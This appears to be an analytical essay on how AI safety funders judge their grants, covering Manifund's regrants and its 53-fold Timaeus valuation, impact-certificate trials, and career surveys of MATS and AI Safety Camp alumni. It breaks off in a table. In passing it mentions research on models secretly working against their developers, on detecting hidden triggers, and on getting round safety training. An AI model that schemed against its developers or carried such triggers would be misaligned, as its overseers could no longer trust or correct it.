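Chen noticed that all three grants were for $100,000 or more, went to established organisations with plenty of money, and came from a single regrantor who was extremely busy. In its review of 2023, Manifund had already written that the five regrantors with the largest budgets tended to make fewer grants and discuss them less. Much of their money looked likely to go unspent until Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave made some last-minute recommendations in December. Manifund thought they could probably have found slightly better projects earlier in the year.

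Chen then qualified almost every part of the pattern he had described. Most regrants come from one person, he wrote, and an organisation with a good record can sometimes use extra money better than a new one. He also acknowledged that busy people are often busy because they are competent, and that famous regrantors make it easier for Manifund to raise money.

In the next cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, regrantors made few grants of this kind. According to Manifund's public dashboard, only four of the 146 grants were for $100,000 or more, and about half were for $5,000 or less. Those four still made up a quarter of the $2 million. The review may have influenced the regrantors, but Manifund had also decided to have more regrantors that year and give each a smaller budget.

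### The successes of 2026

By 2026 the first regrants were three years old, and Manifund's fundraising post presented the ones it thought had turned out best.

| Recipient | Regrants | Regrantors | What Manifund reports since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | 4 | Merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million |
| Robert Long | $7,200 | 1 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
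| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $2,500 and $25,000 | 1 each | Built widely used tools for studying the insides of language models |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | 1 | Became the standard test in its subfield |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | 2 | Has five full-time staff and several new funders |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | 3 | Grew from eight people to about 40 |

The $160 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Eleos AI studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and assessed Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released it. Apollo Research tests models for signs that they would secretly work against their developers, and has done so for OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

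To help choose the successes, Manifund asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI agent, to review its regrants and rank the best in retrospect. The staff thought it had done "a pretty good job" and used its top five choices and its eighth. They didn't explain in the post why they left out the sixth and seventh. An agent that works from public records will tend to favour recipients who became well known, just as Sempere's searches did. A bigger limitation is that Manifund asked only for the best grants. The same agent could probably have sorted all 201 projects into successes, failures and unknowns with little extra work for the staff, who would have needed to check only a sample.

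The two largest grants on the list, which account for 71% of its money, would have done badly on Richardson's test of fit. Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder of AI safety work, so Manifund says it finds Apollo's success less exciting. The WMDP grant was large and came from one busy regrantor, who was also advising the project.

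The WMDP researchers wanted to remove dangerous knowledge from AI models, so they needed a way to measure how much of it a model contained. The regrant paid consultants and contractors to help write questions for a test. *The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety, presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a method for removing the knowledge needed to answer them from a model. The researchers also planned to inform the US standards agency, NIST, but Manifund doesn't report whether that had any effect.

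Hendrycks discloses on the grant's page, Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*, that he will help advise the project. He recommended $280,000, but Manifund cut this to $190,000 because that was all the regrantors had left. It was probably one of the last-minute grants that Manifund complained about in its review of 2023.

So the WMDP grant, which was much like the one to *AI Frontiers*, became one of Manifund's showpieces once it had had time to produce something, as Hendrycks had argued. One important difference is that a doctoral student and an undergraduate led the WMDP project. Manifund has since become more positive about *AI Frontiers* too. Its follow-up to the fundraising post, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, mentions both grants as reasons to want Hendrycks back.

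### Can a few successes prove the programme's value?

Manifund introduces its list by claiming that under hits-based giving a handful of successes "can prove the value of our program". This can be true. If a programme spends $5 million and one grant produces $8 million of value that would not otherwise have existed, the programme was worth its cost even if the other grants produced nothing, and a donor can know this without looking at them.

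Manifund thinks Timaeus alone justifies the programme, because it values the regrants at 53 times their cost. That argument depends on the regrants having caused the $8 million, and on the other grants having done no serious harm. But Richardson thought the later funders would probably have backed Timaeus without the regrants. Richardson also worried that the Epoch benchmark might make AI more dangerous, and studying Timaeus can't rule out similar harm from other grants.

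Even if a programme was certainly worth its cost, it may not be the best use of a donor's next dollar. Manifund was asking for at least $2 million for new grants, and a donor would want to know how often the old ones had succeeded. The list covers seven of the 201 projects and about $740,000 (14%) of the $5.2 million budget.

Some of the remaining money was granted too recently to judge. Regrantors have given about $2 million since April 2025, and a grant from June 2026 is unlikely to have produced a success yet. Before April 2025 they gave about $3.1 million, and roughly a quarter of that went to the listed successes. The other $2.4 million or so is old enough for at least a first look.

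Four grants account for $950,000 of this, more than all the successes put together. Three are the ones that Richardson thought fitted poorly. The fourth, which is larger than any entry on the list, is $400,000 from Aschenbrenner for computing and other expenses on safety projects mentored by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. He gave the first half in 2023 and the rest two months later, after seeing the team's progress. Manifund highlighted the grant in its review of that year but doesn't mention it in the 2026 post. The grant may have gone very well, and donors would have learned more from a sentence on what the researchers produced than from another paragraph on Timaeus.

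For each of the other projects, a donor would want to know whether the recipient did the work, whether anyone used it, and who else paid for it. Other funders can also claim credit for several of Manifund's successes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed Timaeus within months of the regrants, and the Long-Term Future Fund later supported Neuronpedia. Manifund credits Leech's survey first to its own regrantors and later to the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who added $5,000. If every funder counts such a project in full, their claims will add up to more than the project achieved.

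The missing failures also matter for Manifund's own plans. It sensibly wants to give more money to regrantors who have made good grants. To decide whose budget to cut, it needs to know whose grants turned out badly, which a list of successes leaves out. Manifund says it is happy with all its past regrantors, "possibly excepting Qualy the Lightbulb", though that may be mostly politeness towards people it hopes to invite back.

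### What anyone can check

Manifund believes it publishes more detail about each grant than any other AI safety funder, and it may be right. Its public dashboard shows who gave how much to which project and when, along with the regrantors' reasons for funding the larger projects. The dashboard has no column for results, but some recipients have posted a closing report on their project's page.

In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Robert Long asked for five weeks' salary to write a strategy document and do more empirical research. Becker paid for 120 hours at $60 an hour so that Long could spend less time on interviews and job applications. Becker disclosed that he and Long had briefly been housemates, and he doubted that Long needed the money "in some sense". Long filed a closing report more than a year later and apologised for the delay. He called the grant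 "absolutely clutch" and said it had helped him finish a paper with Perez that led to further research, but he didn't mention the strategy document.

Long was already working on that paper when Becker made the grant, so the money may only have brought it forward. It is harder to judge whether the grant contributed to Eleos AI, which Long founded a year later. Becker thought Long should be asking whether to start a research group as soon as possible, and had been nudging him towards more ambitious work for months. If that helped to create Eleos, some of the credit belongs to Becker's advice, which cost nothing. Manifund's post doesn't separate the effect of the advice from that of the grant.

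Manifund also credits a regrant with six months of Joseph Bloom's research. The regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave Bloom $25,000, and according to Manifund's review of 2023, an individual donor, Dylan Mavrides, gave him another $25,000. Bloom sent Abramovitch an update every month, so Manifund could easily find out what Bloom did with the money.

In its first proposal on Manifund, the Timaeus team named the experiments it would run in six months and promised to report the results in papers, which makes the proposal unusually easy to check. Richardson wrote that the team had published numerous papers and had shown that the approach was worth pursuing, but he didn't compare the papers with the proposal. He had also said he wasn't well placed to judge the research.

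Timaeus has been more exacting about its own second grant. In 2024 it asked for $670,000 through Manifund for four projects, and received $80,680. The closing report, Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), goes through them in turn:

- The team didn't publish its planned work on evaluating models, partly because other researchers had taken up the key ideas, but used some of what remained in another paper.
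- It did not build a tool for detecting hidden triggers in models. Somebody else completed a similar project successfully.
- Its work on how models come to prefer simple solutions led to two papers, and the research continues.
- It did not do a planned study of one way to get round a model's safety training, though it later studied related questions.

A reviewer comparing these results with the proposal might find them disappointing, or might think them reasonable for a grant that provided 12% of the money requested. A donor learns more from Timaeus's report than from the size of Resolution's later grant, because Timaeus says which work it dropped and who else paid for the rest.

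Other pages have nothing like this. When Chen approved the Epoch grant, he accepted a very short proposal because Epoch didn't want competitors to learn its plans, and he expected Epoch to publish more once the benchmark was out. Aschenbrenner thought the pilot might be ready that spring and the full version in the summer. Almost two years later, Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI* still contains only the original proposal and the two men's comments, so a donor can't tell from it whether Epoch finished the benchmark.

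## Valuing an early grant by the money its recipient raised later

The claim that Timaeus alone justifies Manifund's regranting is based on a calculation by Manifund (2026). Like Alexander's estimate for ACX Grants, the calculation treats donors as early investors. Timaeus is a charity and has no share price, so Manifund used the grants Timaeus later attracted in place of one.

### The calculation

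1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Regrantors gave $143,000 of this (24%), and nearly all the rest was a $455,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).
2. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.
3. About half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and half from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million, because much of the credit may belong to one of the others, Geoffrey Irving.
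4. $32 million is 53 times $599,700, so the regrants would now be "worth" $7.6 million. Manifund's whole regranting budget to date is $5.2 million.

Manifund says it treats all the donations in a calendar year as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity" (an imaginary share in the good it does) every year. If donors got a tenth of Timaeus for $599,700 in 2023 and a tenth for $32 million in 2026, the price of a share rose 53-fold. But a start-up that issues new shares every year also shrinks its earlier investors' stakes, and Manifund doesn't adjust its figure for this.

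Other assumptions give very different answers. Only the first row of this table is Manifund's own.

| Assumption | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | $7.6m |
| Timaeus gets 57% of the credit, for four of the seven named founders | $21.8m |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | $3.8m |
| Only the unconditional part of Resolution's grant counts | $5.15m |
| Donors in each of the three later years take 20% of the equity | $3.9m |
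| The same, but the regrants are a separate round before SFF's | $13.1m |
| Manifund's method, applied at the end of 2025 | $0.8m |

This one regrant repays the whole budget only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit for Resolution's grant. That seems plausible, but nobody can check it. Resolution's launch post lists four founders from Timaeus, including its head of research, but all the research directors will report to Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

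Resolution may also receive less than the full $160 million. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. Counting only the other $108 million puts the estimated value of the regrants just below the $5.2 million budget. Resolution plans to regrant some of the money to other groups.

The two stated assumptions affect the estimated value of Manifund's stake in opposite directions. Ignoring dilution raises the estimate, since the stake would fall below $5.2 million if later donors took more than about 12% each year. Treating 2023 as a single round lowers it, because the regrantors paid in August, when Timaeus was presumably slightly riskier to fund than when SFF paid that autumn.

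The last row of the table is the most troubling. In 2025 Coefficient gave Timaeus $3.5 million, which would have valued the regrants at about six times their cost. About seven months later they were valued at 53 times their cost, although the work they had paid for in 2023 had not changed. The increase came from one very large funding decision, which Coefficient made six weeks after the first conversation.

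### What a later grant measures

Coefficient's $160 million pays for work that Resolution has mostly not done yet. The grant is evidence that a well-informed funder expects the work to be valuable, but not that AI has become any safer. Resolution describes its research as a set of bets, "all of which could fail". It also wrote at its launch that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how companies build the most advanced models.

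If Resolution had not existed, Coefficient would probably have spent much of the money on other AI safety work. If Resolution does 10% more good with the money than Coefficient's next-best option would have done, the gain is worth $16 million. On Manifund's other assumptions, the regrants' share is about $760,000, which would still be an excellent return on $143,000 but would not cover the programme's cost. If Resolution is no better than the next-best option, even a large grant to it produces no gain.

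This valuation depends on the opinion of Coefficient, Resolution's only funder so far, whereas a company's share price usually reflects the opinions of many buyers. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Manifund thinks Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure, but that is nearly the same as saying that Timaeus ended up in the organisation with the largest grant. If Coefficient has overestimated any of its recipients, the one it gave the most to is a likely candidate.

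Counting several later funders wouldn't necessarily solve this, because funders watch each other. One may take another's grant as a sign of quality, so that three grants rest on one person's judgement. A funder may also hold back to save money if it thinks another will pay, and Manifund complains of "funder chicken", in which each waits for the others. A commenter on Manifund's post recalled that SFF grantmakers had admitted to being less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient to do so. A project can therefore raise little from a funder that thinks highly of it.

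The size of later grants also depends on how rich the funders are. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) connects the next wave of AI safety money to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Large grants have already become more common. Kairos, founded in mid-2024 to bring people into the field, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. An early funder can't credit its own judgment for growth that all grantees shared. If follow-on grants had grown tenfold for everyone since 2023, a 53-fold rise would be only about five times the average increase.

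Some good work never needs much money. Leech's survey of AI safety research, one of Richardson's three favourite regrants, cost $26,000 in all and would score almost nothing on this measure. A grant to someone who then took a government job, as Joseph Bloom did, would also score almost nothing. Resolution, by contrast, needs a great deal of computing, and its founders chose to build one large organisation partly because they thought it could raise money more easily than several small ones. A merger can therefore raise an early grant's score before the merged team has produced anything.

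Money raised is a much better measure when the grant's purpose is to raise money. Open Philanthropy's *Reflecting on Our Recent Effective Giving* describes $1.57 million in grants to 11 groups that fundraise for highly cost-effective charities. Open Philanthropy expected the groups to raise about 4.3 times that amount, after adjustments. A reviewer can later check that forecast against the groups' accounts, but can't judge the value of research this way, because a research group's accounts show only what the research cost.

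### What the measure gets right

Later funding has some advantages over the other evidence about small grants. Large grants are often public, so an outsider can repeat the calculation and dispute it, which isn't possible with Sempere's private ratings. Raising $3.5 million also requires convincing a funder, whereas grantees can rate their own projects 8 out of 10 without convincing anyone. Persuasive applicants will still raise more than their work merits. Lightcone Commons, Habryka's funding platform, warns donors that there are few reliable signs of a good grant and that applicants can game most of them.

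Under this measure, funders also get credit for giving early. A fund can easily impress donors by listing well-known organisations it has supported. Manifund gives the example of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first donation to MATS was probably worth far more than another donation today, but either would let a fund put MATS on its list. The dates of grants therefore matter when comparing funders' records.

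The best evidence that early funding mattered for Timaeus is Hoogland's statement that the regrants let his team start months sooner. His statement addresses what would have happened without the regrants, which the valuation leaves out. Hoogland has reason to be generous to a past funder, but the dates of the regrants and SFF's grant are consistent with his account.

If the regrants moved all of Timaeus's later work forward by three months, a rough value for that gain is the cost of three months of the team's work, about $875,000 at the rate Coefficient paid in 2025. That is six times what the regrantors gave. Manifund would put the value higher. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it automates its own research, and argues that a three-month head start for a safety project is therefore very valuable. But a safety team's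 head start is not the same as a company's lead over its rivals, and it matters only if the work is useful and would otherwise have come too late.

### Giving good pickers more money

Manifund wants to use such valuations to decide who hands out the next round of grants. SFF already runs a version of this, in which selected people, called speculators, make quick grants from a budget. SFF adjusts each budget according to how a later panel rates the grants. In early 2025 it had about 40 speculators with combined budgets of $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. All the money came from one donor, Jaan Tallinn.

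SFF explains the system with an imaginary speculator, Alice, who has a budget of $200,000:

1. Alice recommends $50,000 for a charity, which leaves her $150,000.
2. In SFF's next grant round, the evaluators judge how valuable the first $50,000 for that charity is, compared with the best use of a dollar in the round. They put it at $33,000.
3. Tallinn decides how much to return to all the speculators together. If he chooses three times the total of their scores, Alice gets back $99,000 and ends with $249,000.

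Alice does not receive any of this herself. Her reward is more influence over Tallinn's giving, and the size of that reward depends on his generosity as well as her judgement. If he had returned only the total of the scores, she would have ended with $183,000 for the same grant.

This is fairer than the Timaeus calculation in some ways. SFF scores all the speculation grants, including the bad ones, by a method it published in advance. And because the evaluators value only the first $50,000, a charity that needs little money can score as well as one that needs millions. But they evaluate the charity at the next round, often within months, when it may have few results to show, so Alice's best way to get a larger budget is to guess what the evaluators will like.

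An evaluator may also know the people whose grants she is valuing. Five of the nine evaluators whom SFF (2025) named for that year's round are also on its public list of speculators. SFF removes a person's own scores when it values their grants, but it can't remove the effect of evaluators judging colleagues who may later judge them. Evaluators are also short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a four-time evaluator, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the latest round had more than 200 applications and that SFF asks evaluators for 30 hours' work. That is about nine minutes per application, although he usually spends much longer.

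Lightcone Commons uses a similar idea (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Donors can give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people grants a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next quarterly round goes back into that person's budget. Habryka encourages donors to increase the budgets of people whose grants the evaluators rate highly, and to refund part of the cost of near misses. The platform has finished its first round, but he expected few immediate grants in it.

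A reader of Manifund's post proposed that large funders such as Coefficient should repay small ones in the same way. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient later awarded it $500,000, Coefficient could return $50,000 of that award to the small funder. Small funders would then have a reason to support projects that Coefficient was likely to fund, instead of avoiding them. This would get money to good projects sooner, but it would also reward small funders for choosing the projects that needed them least, since they could not earn a refund on a project that Coefficient would never support.

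### A trial with real investors

Impact certificates go further by letting investors make a profit. A project sells certificates, which are tradable claims on any money that a funder later pays for its results. Investors who expect the project to succeed buy them, which gives it the money to start work. If the project goes well, a charitable funder buys the certificates at a price that reflects the good it has done. Otherwise, the investors lose their money and the funder pays nothing.

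Alexander and the Manifold team tried this in 2023 with small forecasting projects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, up to $20,000 was available for the certificates, and only people who met American wealth or income rules could invest, because the law on such markets was unclear. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Update* reported that an anonymous donor then offered another $20,000 if there were enough good projects.

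Investors funded 18 projects. About six months later, five judges estimated each project's value in dollars, and Alexander offered to pay the median estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that only one project would have made a profit at those prices. In that project, Max Morawski planned to teach rationality and effective altruism to about ten students at the University of Maryland, and got 60. An investor had bought the whole project for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. Alexander and Austin Chen then decided to pay more than the median for two other projects they especially liked, making three projects profitable.

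| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investors' spending | $33,220 |
| Value at the judges' medians | $21,125 |
| Value after the two higher offers | $31,125 |

The investors' loss is not very informative, because Alexander had told them in advance roughly how little he would spend. He was more worried about which projects they had chosen. Their largest investment, $8,000, subsidised some real-money prediction markets, which the judges thought added little to the many that already existed. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built on forecasts, because its creator had priced it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000, which Alexander said would have made it the second most successful project.

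The judges also had trouble valuing Morawski's class. Alexander guessed how many students would become committed to these ideas, subtracted the half he thought would have found them anyway, and arrived at about $100,000. He didn't trust that number, and most of the judges chose a value between $5,000 and $10,000. But Alexander did try to subtract what would have happened without the class, which Manifund did not do for Timaeus.

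The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's project, an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Marcus Abramovitch valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges gave all 18 projects combined. The median valuation was $1,000. Using the median protects the buyer from one eccentric judge, but it also ignores a judge who alone spots a rare success, and hits-based giving depends on such successes. Mehta hadn't finished the project, so the judges had to predict its results, although the certificates were meant to make prediction unnecessary. Alexander offered to let Mehta and his main investor refuse the $1,000 and sell later for up to $10,000, or for nothing if the project failed.

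Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. In its review of 2023, Manifund gave its work on certificates that year a 7, but that score also covered building the website and running a second scheme.

In 2024 they tried a larger version, with more than 50 proposals, some of them on AI safety. Manifund listed SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the next round of ACX Grants among the funders that might buy a year later. This time investors could only win money to give to charity.

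### Why the market stalled

Manifund began as an attempt to build impact markets and hoped that small trials would prove their value. It now thinks this was a mistake. A market needs people who will study each project as carefully as an early investor would, and such people are scarce. When a project needs only a few thousand dollars, pricing it, finding a buyer and dividing the proceeds is too much work to be worthwhile. Manifund's staff also had little to do during the six months between the first sale and the judging, and by then a donor was ready to fund regranting. When Manifund proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a 2026 conference, nobody signed up, though several of the idea's best-known supporters were speaking there.

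Manifund hasn't given up. It thinks that some charitable projects should become companies, which can already sell real shares, and that AI could make it much cheaper to price the rest. In the meantime, it plans to publish valuations in imaginary dollars and persuade donors to trust them. Investors in the 2023 trial had a reason to be careful because they could lose money, and they did on 15 of the 18 projects. Nobody loses money if Manifund has overvalued Timaeus, so donors would need some other check, such as valuations of all the 2023 regrants under a rule that Manifund set before it knew which ones did well.

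## Surveys of later careers at training programmes that small funders support

Funders pay for stipends and training places so that people end up working in the field, and later funding is a poor measure of that. A funder could count how many of its trainees work in the field a year or two later, but small funders have rarely done so. Training programmes have kept better track of their alumni, so donors who want to know whether paying for career changes works have to rely largely on the programmes' figures.

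Small funders have supported at least two programmes with published career data. One is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for two or three months. Bergal and colleagues list a $316,000 grant to MATS from the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2022. After the main programme, many scholars continue their research in a four-month extension. For the spring 2024 extension, MATS expected scholars to find their own funding, which generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy.

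AI Safety Camp, now mostly online and part-time, puts people into teams to try out a research project. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records $200,000 from SFF's 2025 round, including $110,000 in matching money. The camp's organisers list six projects that began there and later received a total of $179,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Larger funders also support training programmes. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.3 million for the research costs of a single MATS cohort, so a small funder can claim only part of the credit for how a programme's alumni did.

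### What MATS alumni reported

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It published the results that autumn as the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. Seventy-two people answered, or 46% of the alumni. Of the respondents, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend or limiting the damage if they don't. Another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently.

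The 78% figure covers only the 46% of alumni who answered the survey. If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in all, and 56 of the 72 said they did alignment work. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 who didn't answer did such work, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them did. It is probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys. If those who didn't answer were half as likely as the others to do alignment work, the share would be about 57%.

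MATS also asked what difference the programme had made. Among the respondents, 78% said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. MATS combined these two answers in its summary, although they express quite different levels of confidence. 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The mentors and the office may have mattered to these people, but the funding for their living costs probably didn't change what they did.

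A smaller follow-up had less encouraging results. About five months after the spring 2024 extension, MATS heard from 18 of its 36 scholars. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety work, and three had no paid work. Because half the group didn't respond, the full-time share of all 36 could be anywhere from 31% to 81%. Most scholars had hoped to join a company that builds the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. It called the unemployment a partial failure of its own support for people leaving the programme.

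### Newer figures, and an unsigned website

In its call for applications to the ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the area. It gave roughly the same figures in its call for summer 2026, by which time it had trained 446 people. Neither recruitment post explains how MATS made the count, but in 2024 MATS said it was looking up where each alumnus worked, because its survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If the 80% comes from that search, it covers people who never answered a survey, and they may have done about as well as those who did. The figure also covers more kinds of work, because "safety/security" is broader than the alignment research that MATS asked about in 2024.

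An outsider got a similar result. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and estimated that about 80% were still in AI safety. He had no formal definition of being in AI safety and told a reader that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". His sample included some current participants. It also left out anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field are probably less likely to mention it.

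Figures from a 2025 survey with 123 respondents need more caution. They appear on a website, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), that names no author or publisher. Whoever made it had MATS's application data and its mentors' evaluations, so it is probably internal work, though MATS doesn't seem to have acknowledged it publicly. If MATS sent the survey to all of its roughly 450 alumni, about 27% replied, a much lower rate than in 2024.

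The site's page on careers, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, is also inconsistent. Its summary gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+" across cohorts, but its table of 106 people shows 83% or more in every cohort. The table also shows that about 81% worked at a leading AI company, so the author must have counted most people in both columns. Nearly a third of the 106 came from the eighth cohort, which took part in the summer of 2025 and had had little time to find jobs. The author calls the survey an upper bound on MATS's impact. Until MATS publishes the results itself, a donor would do better to ignore these percentages.

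### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

The organisers of AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research, a small research firm, $10,000 to assess their programme. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many participants had become AI safety researchers but would not have done so without the camp. This is much closer to what a funder wants to know than the share of alumni who work in the field.

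Arb Research disclosed that both its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft. The published version names Leech as a typical example of a researcher produced by the camp.

Holton used a survey with 24 replies, from about a tenth of all participants, and a search for the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. He found 21 people in the search who had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that followed from it. He then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

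Four of the 24 survey respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If it was pivotal for no one who didn't reply, the rate is 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Holton gave the most weight to the career search and estimated the rate at 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Holton worked out the cost of each additional researcher, assuming 100 participants a year.

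| Annual budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The summary gives the two middle values, $12,000 to $30,000. But 8 successes in 101 is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, which at the larger budget means $20,000 to $75,000. Using publication to define success could also make the count too low or too high, since it leaves out people who went into policy or engineering and never published, and includes people who wrote one paper and left.

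Holton compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund's upskilling grants, which paid an average of $53,000 for a year. He thought the camp compared well even if every grant had produced a new researcher. The comparison leaves out what other funders spend on the same person. One commenter started at the camp, went on to MATS and its extension, and then did about a year of independent research. MATS later put its cost at $35,000 per scholar, and Holton and Yagudin estimate that supporting an independent researcher costs about $80,000 a year. At those prices, the commenter's training and first year of research cost well over $100,000, most of it spent after the camp.

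### Objections and replies

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated as a single programme. Holton agreed and said this was why he trusted the data from the three online camps most. Leech thought the assessment should have stressed that its estimate probably doesn't apply to the other camps.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS and is a Manifund regrantor, questioned the emphasis on new researchers. He said that much of MATS's impact comes from speeding up people who might have entered the field anyway, and that good mentors are scarcer than money. He also thought Holton should have counted people whom such programmes had helped become research leaders. Holton replied that he had treated effects he couldn't measure as negligible to keep the estimate conservative.

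If Kidd is right about MATS, the 80% figure is a poor measure of the programme's main effect, because it doesn't show whether MATS sped anyone up. A question about timing in the 2024 survey came closer to measuring that effect. In response, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Estimates of each researcher's value can change a lot with the assumptions, as an exchange between Holton and Joel Becker shows. Holton supposed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years' worth of good research, which gives 333 research years per $1 million. Becker replied that the model Holton was comparing this with discounts each later year by 20%, so even an endless career is worth only five years. The model also counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton applied the discount, which cut ten years to about 4.5,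 and assumed that half the recruits became scientists and the rest counted for nothing. This lowered his estimate to about 75 research years per $1 million. He added that a three-year delay before the person starts would halve it again.

### What counts as a career in AI safety

Suppose Ines, a software engineer, finishes a training programme in August 2023. She then lives on a grant for six months while doing independent research, which she describes in a forum post but never writes up as a paper. In late 2024 she joins an AI company, where she makes training new models more efficient and sometimes helps the safety team with its tools.

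| Scoring rule | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her own description of her work, in January 2024 | Independent alignment research | Success |
| New publications by August 2025 | None apart from her training project | No success |
| Her employer and team in 2026 | An AI company, outside the safety team | No success, or harm |

All three rules lead to accurate descriptions of what Ines did. The first is roughly the one MATS used in 2024, the second is close to Holton's, and the third is similar to what some of Clay's readers wanted to know.

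People disagree most sharply about jobs at AI companies. Alumni on the companies' safety teams generally described their work to MATS as alignment, though some also ticked "capabilities" (work that makes AI more powerful). MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, a single person, after removing people who had finished the programme or answered the survey too late to be included. Even the person doing the job can find it hard to classify. One of the three alumni whom MATS still listed under capabilities described the work as alignment and pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a language model) at Anthropic. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the people in his sample worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

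The organisers of AI Safety Camp list jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind among their alumni's positions, but say they consider those at OpenAI "net negative" and are seriously concerned about the others. Holton and Yagudin, whom the camp had hired, count one participant's move from Google to OpenAI's team for the safety of very advanced AI as a successful career in AI safety, although by the organisers' standard it did harm.

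Independent research is a larger category and almost as doubtful as a sign of success. Kidd said that 63% of past MATS scholars had applied for money to continue as independent researchers straight after the programme, and that 85% of those had received it, which is more than half of all scholars. A survey taken while that funding lasted would count them as working in the field, partly because a funder was paying them to. If the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the extension, some of the success it measured would be a result of its own additional funding.

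After its summer 2023 programme, MATS wrote that a scholar's career is hard to judge until 3 to 12 months afterwards. The extension takes up four of those months, so a year is probably the earliest useful date for a survey. But the longer a reviewer waits, the more programmes and funders will have contributed to the result. For example, Manifund counts Apollo Research among its "top hits", AI Safety Camp counts two of Apollo's founders and four of its employees as alumni, and a respondent to the MATS survey wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

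Someone also has to decide which jobs are relevant. At MATS in 2024, the alumni judged their own jobs. Clay made the judgement himself, as did the Long-Term Future Fund manager who counted 14 successes among 18 grantees. All of them had some reason to be generous, if only because they cared about the field. One MATS alumnus was a postdoctoral researcher on other subjects who still thought about alignment in their spare time, and a reviewer could reasonably score that either way. Clay has offered to share his raw data with people who have a good use for it, so a funder that disagrees with his judgements could score the same 647 careers by its own rule.

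## How rare successes and missing comparison groups limit a hit rate

A more careful reviewer could fix many of the faults in these reviews, for example by contacting more grantees or publishing a rule for what counts as a success. But very large successes may be so rare that a review contains none, and no reviewer can observe what a grantee would have done without the money.

### How easily a review can miss the largest successes

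If a share *p* of a funder's grants turn out to be very large successes, the chance that a set of *n* grants contains none of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody has measured *p* for AI safety grants. If it is one in a hundred, the chances are as follows.

| Set of grants | Number | Chance of no very large success |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF grants that Sempere rated | 23 | 79% |
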